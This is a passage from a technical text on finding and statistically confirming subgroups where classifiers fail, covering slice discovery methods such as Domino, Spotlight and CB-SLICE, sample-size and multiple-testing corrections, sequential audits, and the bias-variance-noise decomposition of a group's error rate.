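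4. Describe what the cases in the worst clusters have in common.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a very simple version with k-means, a standard clustering method. They embedded each case using the numbers the classifier computes just before its final output. K-means places *k* points among the embedded cases, assigns each case to the nearest point, and moves each point to the average of its cases. It repeats the last two steps until the clusters settle.

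They ran k-means on only the images of collapsed lungs, with *k* from 2 to 5. For each *k*, they took the clusters with more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. They then did the same for MURA, a public dataset of bone X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal".

| Trait | Share of all cases in the class | Share of the high-error cluster | Share of the low-error cluster |
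|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among collapsed lungs | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Metal hardware, among abnormal bones | 11% | 29% | 26% |
| Degenerative joint disease, among abnormal bones | 43% | 12% | 8% |

On the chest X-rays, k-means nearly reproduced the radiologist's finding. An auditor who compared the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains, although the researchers already knew what to look for.

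Clustering failed on the bone X-rays. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware and only 0.76 on those with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained nearly the same proportions of both kinds of image. Degenerative disease is often subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been correct answers scored against wrong labels.

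This version of k-means also groups cases by similarity alone and calculates error rates afterwards, so it can easily split a failing group between clusters or hide it in a large one.

### Domino and Spotlight

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, put the errors into the clustering itself. Their method assumes that every case belongs to one of several slices and that each slice has its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of classifier outputs. It then looks for the slices that best account for the data, by maximising

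sum over cases *i* of log [ sum over slices *j* of P(S*ⱼ*) × P(*zᵢ* | S*ⱼ*) × P(*yᵢ* | S*ⱼ*)^γ × P(*ŷᵢ* | S*ⱼ*)^γ ]

P(S*ⱼ*) is the share of cases in slice *j*. The next term measures how well the embedding *zᵢ* fits that slice, using a bell-shaped distribution around the slice's centre. The last two terms are the probabilities, within the slice, of the true label *yᵢ* and of the classifier's output *ŷᵢ*. The program alternates between estimating which slice each case belongs to and updating each slice's description.

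γ sets how much weight the method gives to errors relative to similarity. Suppose a missed fracture fits the embeddings of two equally large slices equally well. In slice A, 80% of the cases are fractures, and in slice B, 20% are. The classifier outputs "no fracture" for 80% of the cases in both. The missed fracture is then four times as likely to belong to A as to B with γ = 1, and about a million times as likely (4¹⁰) with γ = 10. A high γ therefore produces slices made up almost entirely of one kind of error, whose cases may have little else in common. A low γ brings the method closer to ordinary clustering.

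Domino also suggests a description of each slice. It uses cross-modal embeddings, which place images and phrases in the same space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog". Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the result. It subtracts the class average so that it doesn't describe every slice of bird photographs as "bird".

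To measure success, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained at least one known group on which the classifier did badly. The group was rare in training, had many wrong labels, or broke a correlation the classifier relied on, as an untreated collapsed lung does.

Domino identified 36% of the groups, and no earlier method identified more than 23%. On photographs, its top description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of failure. This was a clear advance in 2022, but Domino still missed nearly two thirds of the groups the researchers knew were there. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier treats everyone equally well, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of a false sense of security.

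In one of their comparisons, a crude method that only sorts cases into correct positives, correct negatives, false positives and false negatives beat Domino's clustering on photographs when the failure came from a broken correlation. This result favours the human reader, because the missed collapsed lungs came from the same type of failure and the radiologist was reading the false negatives.

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches for regions of high loss without dividing up the whole dataset. It places a sphere in the embedding space, gives each case more weight the closer it lies to the centre, and moves and resizes the sphere to maximise the weighted average loss. A minimum total weight stops the sphere from shrinking onto a few extreme cases. After finding one region, Spotlight discounts the losses there and searches again.

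The size of the sphere is a judgement call. Spheres covering 0.1% of the data were too selective to show any common theme, and those covering 10% were too broad. D'Eon and colleagues settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data.

They also tested Spotlight on a classifier that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Spotlight found reviews written in Spanish, which the classifier consistently marked as negative. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a complaint about a waste of money labelled as a four- or five-star review. This is the problem with high-loss lists that we would expect from the labelling example in the previous section.

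The results were less convincing on chest X-rays. Spotlight picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to see in the high-loss list. The researchers said they lacked the radiology expertise to tell what the other regions had in common.

### Putting a slice into words

*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that current methods find variation in performance, but that the resulting groups may make no clinical sense. A hospital cannot collect more data on a group labelled only "cluster 7" without knowing what its cases have in common.

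Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, measured how often recorded traits can explain the slices. They clustered 22,281 chest X-rays into 15 groups by embedding and by the output of a classifier for enlarged hearts. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups. For each group, they calculated which of more than 80 recorded traits were unusually common.

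Many groups differed in how the X-ray was taken or in whether the patient had tubes, lines or a pacemaker. Age, sex and ethnicity explained much less. But the researchers' descriptions of seven of the 15 groups include the word "unknown". Two groups had the same description, "support devices, unknown", yet the classifier detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other.

The worst group illustrates the earlier concern about clustering on a classifier's own outputs. Its defining trait was that the classifier labelled nearly everyone in it positive, catching 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly clearing only 2% of the other patients. The group may still contain a real problem, since its AUROC was only 0.67, but describing it as patients the classifier flags doesn't explain the errors.

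Written records can supply the missing words. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to radiologists' reports and to technical data stored with the image. Its program looks for words that are more common in the error slice than in correctly classified cases of the same class.

They trained classifiers with three planted weaknesses and scored the search by precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical cases in the best slice that belong to the planted group. The planted group made up 20% of the test cases. The last row shows the group's share of all errors, without any search.

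| What the program could use | Broken correlation with medical devices | Side views rare in training | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Technical data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| No search: all errors together | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

In the first experiment, the distinctive words included "tube" and "line", which would have pointed an auditor to the medical devices. The 0.91 for side views is less impressive than it looks, because the technical data include the view and a simple breakdown by view would have revealed the failures. With wrong labels, only about half of the combinations did better than no search. Each test set contained only 300 images, and results improved when the failing group made up a larger share of them.

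### Named concepts

The methods above find a slice and then describe it, often with the help of a separate model, so the description may have little to do with why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "dark skin" and "asymmetry" for a photograph of a mole, and then predicts the final category from those concepts alone.

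CB-SLICE changes one concept at a time in the misclassified cases and measures how much the final output changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest effect and clusters the errors by the classifier's predictions for those concepts. It then repeats the changes to find which concepts determine whether a case belongs to a cluster, and uses them to describe the cluster.

In one example, the classifier mistook land birds for water birds. Many of the photographs showed water in the background, a known weakness of the classifier, but it still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE traced this group of errors to a wrong prediction of "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

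In other slices, the classifier predicts every concept correctly but still gets the category wrong, usually because the combination was rare in training. One such slice is blond men without a big nose, who make up about 1.5% of the men. Knowing this helps in choosing a fix, such as collecting more examples of the rare combination instead of teaching the classifier to judge size.

On four image datasets with known failing groups, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 was between 0.78 and 1.00. Domino's was between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same concept-based classifiers, and Spotlight and k-means never exceeded 0.25. But using CB-SLICE on an ordinary classifier requires adding or training a concept layer, and somebody has to supply the list of concepts. CB-SLICE cannot describe a group by a trait that is missing from the list. Labelling subclasses in advance has a similar weakness, although a hundred simple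 traits can be combined to describe far more than a hundred groups.

### Language models that propose causes

Language models can suggest traits in free text, so the search isn't limited to the fixed list. According to *CASPER* (2026), one such method, LADDER, retrieves sentences that match what sets the misclassified cases apart, and a language model turns them into theories about which attributes the classifier is misusing.

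VibE (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive program from Apple for finding patterns in a classifier's errors. The team began by interviewing seven of the company's engineers. One described a food classifier that did badly on certain photographs of burgers, which also showed bread and side dishes. The engineer couldn't tell which of these, if any, was causing the errors. The engineers seldom tested their theories about the causes of errors and often went straight to changing the model or the data.

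VibE groups similar images and uses GPT-4, a language model, to summarise each group. It then gives the language model captions for the ten worst and ten best results in a group and asks for ten concepts more typical of the worst. It ranks the concepts by how well they separate the two sets of images, measured by AUROC. Users can also search the whole dataset for a concept, such as "people wearing hats", and compare the error rates.

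The ranking is a weak filter because, with ten images on each side, chance alone can move an AUROC far from 0.5. If all ten concepts were irrelevant and independent of each other, the best would still typically score about 0.7. The search across the whole dataset is therefore more valuable. Yuan and colleagues evaluated VibE through three case studies and expert interviews, which can show that engineers find it helpful but not how often its suggestions are right.

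Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, measured this for programs that locate objects in images. Their method runs as follows:

1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as "bicycle at night".
2. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, captions parts of sample images. The language model turns recurring details in the captions into further theories.
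3. The vision-language model judges how well each object in the data fits each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The program keeps a theory if errors become more common as the fit improves.

The last step checks for a consistent trend instead of applying a simple cut-off to the error rate. The group "trash containers that look like trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" sounded plausible but showed no consistent trend, so the program dropped it.

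For the benchmark, three computer-vision researchers read the errors of several object detectors and defined 21 failing groups. Annotators spent 1,500 hours labelling the cases for this and a related task. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best alternative, HiBug2, which searches combinations of simple tags. GH-ESD produced 102 theories, few enough for an auditor to read. A language model used as judge found that 74% of them matched a real failing group and that together they covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, more than an auditor could realistically read, of which 36% matched, covering 71% of the groups.

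Theories from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, while those drawn from the images scored only 0.21. So the method depends mostly on failures that a language model can already propose. These could still greatly help designers who hadn't thought of them, but the result is less reassuring for groups found only in one hospital or city. The benchmark may also overstate the method's performance, because experts probably picked familiar difficulties. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the detectors' outputs with correct answers for every object outside the chosen groups, whereas real errors include many that fit no pattern.

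Scores from different papers aren't comparable. On Waterbirds, a standard dataset of land and water birds, Zhang and colleagues list a precision at 10 of 1.00 for Domino. Konforti and colleagues measured 0.53 with an ordinary classifier, but they drew their validation cases from the training data, where the misleading backgrounds are more common. This may explain part of the difference. The scores also don't measure whether a person looking at a slice would draw the right conclusion, which a separate user study examined.

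### When the embedding has lost the trait

Every method that clusters embeddings depends on the embedding still containing the trait that matters. D'Eon and colleagues point out that the trait can be missing in the cases an auditor cares about. If a classifier has learned to tell land birds from water birds by the background, its embedding will mostly represent backgrounds, and no search within it can separate the birds. Similarly, if a classifier ignores some feature of a group of patients, its embedding may not distinguish those patients from everyone else.

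An embedding from a separate model, trained on more varied data, should reduce the risk. Eyuboglu and colleagues found some support for this on photographs, where the classifier's own embedding scored nearly 15 percentage points lower in precision at 10 than embeddings from two general-purpose models. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading correlation, presumably because its embedding then has to represent the misleading feature. The smaller gap fits the success of k-means with chest drains.

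But general-purpose embeddings also lose information. Muthyala and colleagues tested five widely used models on chest X-rays from three collections totalling 492,724 images. They added tiny marks or patches of blur to half of the images and trained a simple classifier to identify the altered images from their embeddings. With the standard whole-image embedding, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524, barely better than guessing. When they used only the part of the model's output that covered the altered spot, the AUROC was close to 1.

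The same thing happened with real abnormalities. With the whole-image embedding, AUROC was up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same type. With only the region around the lesion, AUROC was at least 0.899 for every model and lesion type. The models had encoded the small lesions but lost that information when they condensed the image into one list of numbers.

A classifier that misses early tumours could therefore be failing a group that a slice discovery method cannot detect. Liu and colleagues used one of the five models, BiomedCLIP, in their search. Focusing on the right region solves the problem, but an auditor searching for an unknown pattern usually doesn't know where to look.

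*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) generalizes the objection. Training encourages a classifier to ignore differences that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the type of scanner. If the classifier still fails on images from one scanner, its embedding may have suppressed the difference that would explain the errors.

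They therefore avoided embeddings. For each X-ray, they measured how much of the image consists of detail at each scale, from broad shapes to fine detail. This gives a profile of the image's sharpness and noise, whatever it depicts. They then clustered the X-rays by the shape of these profiles. AUROC varied up to nearly twice as much between clusters as between random groups with the same sizes and the same mix of healthy and sick patients. This is good evidence that image quality is related to the classifier's errors.

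Their most striking result is harder to interpret. On X-rays from one US collection, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.835 for fluid around the lungs. The AUROC was at least 0.824 in every group defined by age, sex or X-ray direction, but only 0.645 in the worst slice. That figure matches the result for their "outliers", which they formed by merging all clusters of fewer than ten images. These images had unusual profiles, but not necessarily similar ones, so the slice may be a mix of unusual images rather than a real group. Across nine combinations of illness and hospital data, the classifier did worse on the outliers in seven and better in two.

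Halimi and colleagues did not cluster the same images with Domino or a similar method, so they haven't shown that embeddings would miss these failures. They also found no obvious visual or demographic difference that explained the slices. A hospital could check whether such images come from a particular machine or ward, and so from particular patients, but the profile alone doesn't identify those patients.

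Each kind of embedding loses different information, so an auditor has reason to search with more than one and to include a simple measure of image quality. Inspecting the misclassified images by eye avoids this loss. The radiologist who noticed the missing drains was looking at the X-rays themselves, from which nothing had been filtered out.

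## Testing whether a suspected group is real

A pattern in the errors is only grounds for suspicion. Before paying for more data, an organisation needs to know whether the classifier really does worse on the group. It can't test this on the cases that raised the suspicion, because the auditor or the program chose cases the classifier had got wrong.

Suppose 2,000 of the city's 10,000 applicants rent their homes, and the classifier gets 5% of them wrong, the same as its overall error rate. A slice discovery method might group 40 of the 100 errors on renters with 10 correctly classified renters. This slice has an error rate of 80% and the obvious description "renters", even though the classifier is no less accurate on renters than on applicants overall.

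Comparing many slices also produces false leads, even if the program ignored the errors when it formed the slices. Among 1,000 slices of 50 cases, all with a true error rate of 5%, most will contain fewer than five errors, but about three will contain eight or more by chance, an error rate of at least 16%. An auditor who picks the worst slice will almost always find an observed error rate more than three times the average.

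A group chosen for its extreme result will usually look more extreme than it is, and the standard confidence interval will miss the true value too often. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, describe it in clinical trials, where researchers search the results for patients whom a drug harms.

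Their correction repeats the search many times on randomly reweighted data, measures how much the winning group's result is inflated on average, and subtracts that amount. This works only if a computer can repeat the search by a fixed rule. Nobody can rerun a radiologist's reading of the missed collapsed lungs hundreds of times, so we think fresh cases are the better remedy after an error audit.

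### How often people's suspicions are right

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw the right conclusion from a slice. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and studied its errors on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. An error was a photograph in which the model failed to detect the object.

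The researchers prepared 60 slices. Domino produced 20, and PlaneSpot, a similar method with a different embedding and clustering algorithm, produced another 20. The other 20 were random samples of errors, to imitate an auditor who reads errors in no particular order.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices without knowing where the slices came from. For each slice, they saw 20 images, described the group on which they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted their description. This gave 180 descriptions, or hypotheses, three for each slice.

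Johnson and colleagues then looked for images that matched each hypothesis, whether or not the model had got them wrong. A second model ranked the images by similarity to the description, and the researchers checked the top ones by hand until they had up to 40 matches. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matches, which left 136. For each of these they estimated

performance gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on images that match the hypothesis

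and counted the hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. In the running example, accuracy is 95% overall and 70% in the hidden group, so the gap is 25 points and a description of the group would count as correct. A group with a 20% error rate, four times the average, would not meet this standard.

| What the students saw | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
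|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot slices | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino slices | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over random errors could be due to chance. The individual verdicts are also rough, because an accuracy estimated from 15 to 40 images can easily be off by ten points.

The 35% for random errors may understate how well a good auditor can find groups by eye. The students were not specialists in the subject matter, saw only 20 images at a time, and could not look up further examples to test an idea. Several asked for more images. A radiologist with 100 errors and a set of correctly classified cases would be in a better position, though the study did not test this.

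A slice that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. Among hypotheses from Domino and PlaneSpot that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues suggest that, as in the renters example, the methods are rewarded for picking out the errors within a group, even if the model does well on the rest of it. This casts doubt on earlier evaluations that took a slice's coherence as a sign of success.

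The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave the same description, such as broccoli on pizza, for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Disagreement matters because the description determines what data the organisation collects next. Johnson and colleagues propose using this disagreement by having several people discuss the candidate descriptions, which would at least produce more than one hypothesis to test.

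### Checking the suspicion on fresh cases

A proper check has four steps:

1. Write the group down as a rule that somebody else could apply without knowing which cases the classifier got wrong.
2. Draw fresh cases that match the rule, whether or not they are errors.
3. Estimate the performance gap, with an interval that shows the uncertainty.
4. Correct for the number of groups tested.

When the records contain the relevant traits, a rule such as "rents and is under 30" is easy to write and unambiguous. For *Divisi*, Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) interviewed three data scientists with long experience of analysing groups. The interviewees valued clear-cut rules for explaining a model's behaviour to less technical colleagues, but said they had trouble judging whether the differences they saw were real.

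Suspected groups are harder to pick out in text and images. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who notices that a toxic-comment classifier has flagged several harmless comments about Muslims and wants to know whether the errors are systematic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey. The paper's program, SemSlicer, expresses the suspected group as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is related to Muslims, and has a language model answer it for every comment in the dataset.

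The language model's mistakes affect the estimate. If a fifth of the cases it assigns to the hidden group belong elsewhere, the measured error rate will be about 25% (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 4.5%) instead of 30%. Mistakes can also create a false group. Zhang and colleagues warn that a high error rate may come from noisy grouping or from a language model reporting false matches. A person should therefore check a sample of the matches without seeing whether the classifier got them right. The group's description also needs careful wording, since a comment about Turkey may have nothing to do with Muslims.

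The organisation has to set the fresh cases aside before anyone starts reading errors. If it instead removes the errors the auditor has read and tests the group on the remaining cases, the classifier will look better than it is, because only errors were removed. If the auditor reads 100 of the city's 500 errors, and 12 of them are from the hidden group, the group goes from 60 errors in 200 cases to 48 in 188. Its error rate then appears to be 26% instead of 30%.

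### How many cases the check needs

If *n* members of a group have true labels and the classifier gets a share *e* of them wrong, the 95% interval for the group's error rate is approximately

*e* ± 1.96 × √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

To estimate an error rate of 30% to within ten points, the city needs *n* = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1², or about 81 group members. If it labels randomly drawn cases, it needs about 4,050 to get that many members of a group that makes up 2% of applicants. For a group that makes up 0.2%, it needs about 40,500, which is four times the number of cases in the entire trial.

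If the rule uses only the application form, the city can apply it first and investigate only the 81 people who match, which saves most of the labelling. It still has to wait for about 40,500 applications to find 81 members of the smaller group. If the trait comes to light only during an investigation, the city has to investigate all of those applications.

Often the city wants to know only whether the group does worse than everyone else, which can take fewer cases. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for comparing two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

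*n* = [2.8 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / (gap − tolerance)]²

labelled cases in total. Here *s* is √(*e*(1 − *e*)) for each group, and the tolerance is the largest gap the auditor would accept. The formula assumes that the auditor divides the cases in proportion to *s*₁ and *s*₂, which means taking more from the group whose results vary more. We applied it to a suspected group and to everyone else, who have an error rate of 4.5%.

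| Group's true error rate | Tolerance | Labelled cases needed | Of these, from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 54 | 37 |
| 30% | 10 points | 145 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 668 | 395 |

These numbers are rough, especially the smallest, but a moderate problem takes far more group members to confirm than a severe one. An error rate of 10% is more than double everyone else's, yet confirming it takes over ten times as many members as confirming a rate of 30%.

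A check that finds no significant gap may therefore be very weak evidence that there is none. Suppose the fresh data contain 20 members of a group. The classifier would have to get at least four of them wrong for the group's error rate to be significantly above 4.5%. If the group's true error rate is 10%, the classifier will get that many wrong only about 13% of the time.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that an audit's output looks the same whether there is no disparity or the group was too small to reveal one. They audited simulated patient data for 16 diseases, grouping the patients in 15 ways, such as by income or housing. The number of significant results for each grouping correlated only moderately with the size of its gap (0.56). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest one the test could have detected. An auditor who reports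 "no significant difference" should also report that smallest detectable gap. It would have made the silent trial in intensive care, with its unresolved gap of 26 points between white and Black patients, easier to interpret.

### Testing many groups at once

If a classifier treats 20 unrelated groups equally well, an auditor who tests each one at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups is tested at the 0.25% level.

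The correction makes real problems harder to detect. The table shows its effect on slices of 50 cases when the normal error rate is 5%.

| Slices tested | Errors needed in a slice | Chance of detecting a true rate of 30% | Chance of detecting a true rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | over 99% | 78% |
| 5 | 8 | 99% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 92% | 12% |

Testing a few strong suspicions on the fresh data is therefore better than testing everything. An auditor who considers 30 traits while reading errors, but tests only three of them on the fresh data, needs to correct for three tests, not 30.

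Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, since "women" and "women under 25" will tend to give similar results. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a method that takes the overlap into account. It relies on the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing cases at random from the existing sample, with some cases appearing more than once and others not at all. It works as follows:

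1. List the groups and calculate each one's observed gap, meaning its error rate minus the overall rate.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample as large as the original and recalculate every gap.
3. Note the largest amount by which any group's new gap exceeds its observed gap. Scale the amounts first, so that the smallest groups, whose error rates swing the most, don't dominate.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest amount stays below 95% of the time.
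5. Convert that value back to each group's scale and subtract it from the group's observed gap.

This produces a lower bound on every group's true gap. With a large sample, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds are right at once, so the auditor can pick out the worst group without correcting further. The list of groups can be infinite, such as every possible age range, if the rules that define them are simple enough.

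The guarantee is weaker in small samples. In one set of simulations, Cherian and Candès aimed for bounds that would all hold 90% of the time. The bounds all held 81% to 85% of the time with 100 to 400 cases, and 88% of the time with 1,600.

Requiring all the bounds to be right at once is a strict standard. Cherian and Candès also provide a way to flag groups that limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. We think this suits the loop better, because a false flag leads to one unnecessary round of data collection, while an overly strict test misses a failing group.

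Cherian and Candès applied their method to COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, using records of 6,781 people. An earlier analysis had found that African-American defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk score. Cherian and Candès tested combinations of race, sex and age, and flagged those with a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among African-American defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young, which a comparison by race alone would have missed.

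The bootstrap accounts only for groups on the list, and nobody can list every group that a person reading errors might think of. When there are too many candidate groups to test directly, Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the data, using one part to find a short list of groups and the other to test those groups.

### Tests that can stop early

When each true label requires an investigation, the city would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But it can't run an ordinary significance test after every case, because if it checks often enough, the result will eventually be significant even when nothing is wrong.

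Sequential tests solve this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the city suspects that a group's error rate is 30% instead of 5%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time it labels a case from the group, it multiplies the stake by 6 (0.30/0.05) if the classifier was wrong and by about 0.74 (0.70/0.95) if it was right.

If the true error rate is 5% or less, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. So the city can check the stake after every case and declare a problem as soon as it reaches 20. If the true rate is 30%, the stake takes about a dozen cases on average to reach 20. If the true rate is 10%, the stake tends to shrink and will probably never reach 20, because the city bet on a much higher error rate. More flexible versions adjust the bet as the labels come in.

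In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) compared a related sequential test with one that always used up to 4,000 cases. They audited classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested whether the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by more than five percentage points.

| True gap between men and women | Average cases used | Runs that correctly found a violation | Same, with 4,000 cases |
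|---|---|---|---|
| About 17 points | 191 to 215 | 100% | 100% |
| About 9 points | 2,349 to 2,412 | 70% to 75% | 95% to 100% |

The remaining runs ended without an answer. A harder test compared how often the classifiers recognised men and women who really earned that much. The gaps were about 8 points, and the sequential test found them in only 20% to 30% of runs. Stopping early saves a lot of testing when the gap is large, but little when it is close to the tolerance. The simple bet above keeps false alarms to an exact limit, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping rule does.

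With several groups, the auditor can run a separate bet on each. A Bonferroni correction then raises the target, so with ten groups one stake has to reach 200 instead of 20. Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, show that this ignores useful evidence when many groups have problems, because it uses only the largest stake. Multiplying the stakes together is much faster then, but very slow when only one group is failing. Their balanced test gives equal weight to the average of the stakes and their product.

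One experiment used a medical image classifier with ten groups, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. The classifier's predictions were noticeably biased in eight of the ten, and the balanced test was among the quickest to detect a problem. After the predictions were corrected for every group except colon images, the balanced test was nearly as quick as the Bonferroni version. However, the balanced test shows only that at least one group has a problem, so the auditor still has to find out which.

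Sequential tests can also be applied to reports of harm as they arrive. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) do this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, correcting for the number of groups. On data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, they identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data originally used to find them. The approach depends on assumptions about who reports harm.

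All of these tests assume that the auditor has named the groups, or at least the traits that define them, in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. In its test, the auditor can switch to a different group after each case and still keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%. The auditor does this by betting against the claim that every group above a certain size meets a minimum accuracy.

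One test used a system that extracts 28 kinds of information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes with a language model. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% on the worst category. An automated auditor that was given the embeddings but not the categories learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the exact place to look needed only 15 to 25 cases.

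This is useful for deciding whether to keep searching, but it can't replace the check on a named group. The test can establish that some group falls short without identifying it or measuring its error rate, and the city needs a description of the group before it can collect data. The experiments also considered only groups that made up at least 5% of cases, which would exclude the hidden group in the running example. Passing is also weak evidence, because the system often passed when Zhou and colleagues planted failures and used less capable auditors.

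## Collecting data for the failing group, and when more data helps

Once fresh cases have confirmed that a classifier does worse on a group, collecting more examples of that group often helps. It can also waste a lot of money, because some failures have causes that more examples won't fix. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's error rate into three parts, each with its own remedy.

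Imagine that the city could train its classifier many times, each time on a different random sample of past cases. Each applicant would then have a majority output, the one that most of these classifiers give. There is also a best possible output, the one that is right most often for people with the same recorded details. The group's error rate is

*e*ᵍ = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible output. If the form records only monthly income, two people with irregular earnings may submit identical forms although only one of them qualifies.
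- Bias is how often the majority output differs from the best possible one. It is high when the type of model is too simple for the patterns in the group. The word is a statistical term here and has nothing to do with prejudice.
- Variance is how often a single trained classifier departs from the majority output. It is high when the training data contain few examples of the group.

The exact formula needs some adjustments for yes-or-no outputs. For instance, when the majority output is wrong, an output that differs from it is correct, so variance counts as negative.

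The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in the three parts. The gap in the running example might break down as follows (the figures are invented).

| | Hidden group | Everyone else | Difference | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 2% | 4 points | Record more information about each case |
| Bias | 4% | 1% | 3 points | Use a different type of model |
| Variance | 20% | 1.5% | 18.5 points | Collect more cases from the group |
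| Error rate | 30% | 4.5% | 25.5 points | |

Here more cases could remove most of the gap. If the group's noise were 20% and its variance 6%, more cases could lower its error rate by at most six points.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between two groups, a model without extra information can perform equally well on both only by performing worse than it could on at least one. Some fairness methods do this, for example by randomising some outputs. Chen and colleagues consider this unethical in medicine.

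Variance is the easiest part of the error to estimate, because developers can retrain the classifier on resampled data and count how often its outputs change. Bias and noise are hard to separate because nobody knows the best possible output. But noise doesn't depend on the model, so if another type of model does much better on the group with the same data and similar variance, some of the original model's error came from bias.

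### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tried this diagnosis on three tasks, and the answer was different each time.

The first task was to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The classifier missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negatives by 40%. But the researchers estimated that unlimited data of the same kind would leave gaps of about four percentage points in false negatives and eight in false positives. Even unlimited data would therefore close only about a third of the measured false negative gap and none of the false positive gap.

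They therefore looked for clusters of people with an unusually large gap. Among executives and managers, the classifier missed 41.2% of high-earning women and only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. The gap among managers may be larger because the recorded details explain men's salaries better than women's, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs might help. Chen and colleagues did not collect that information, so this remains a guess.

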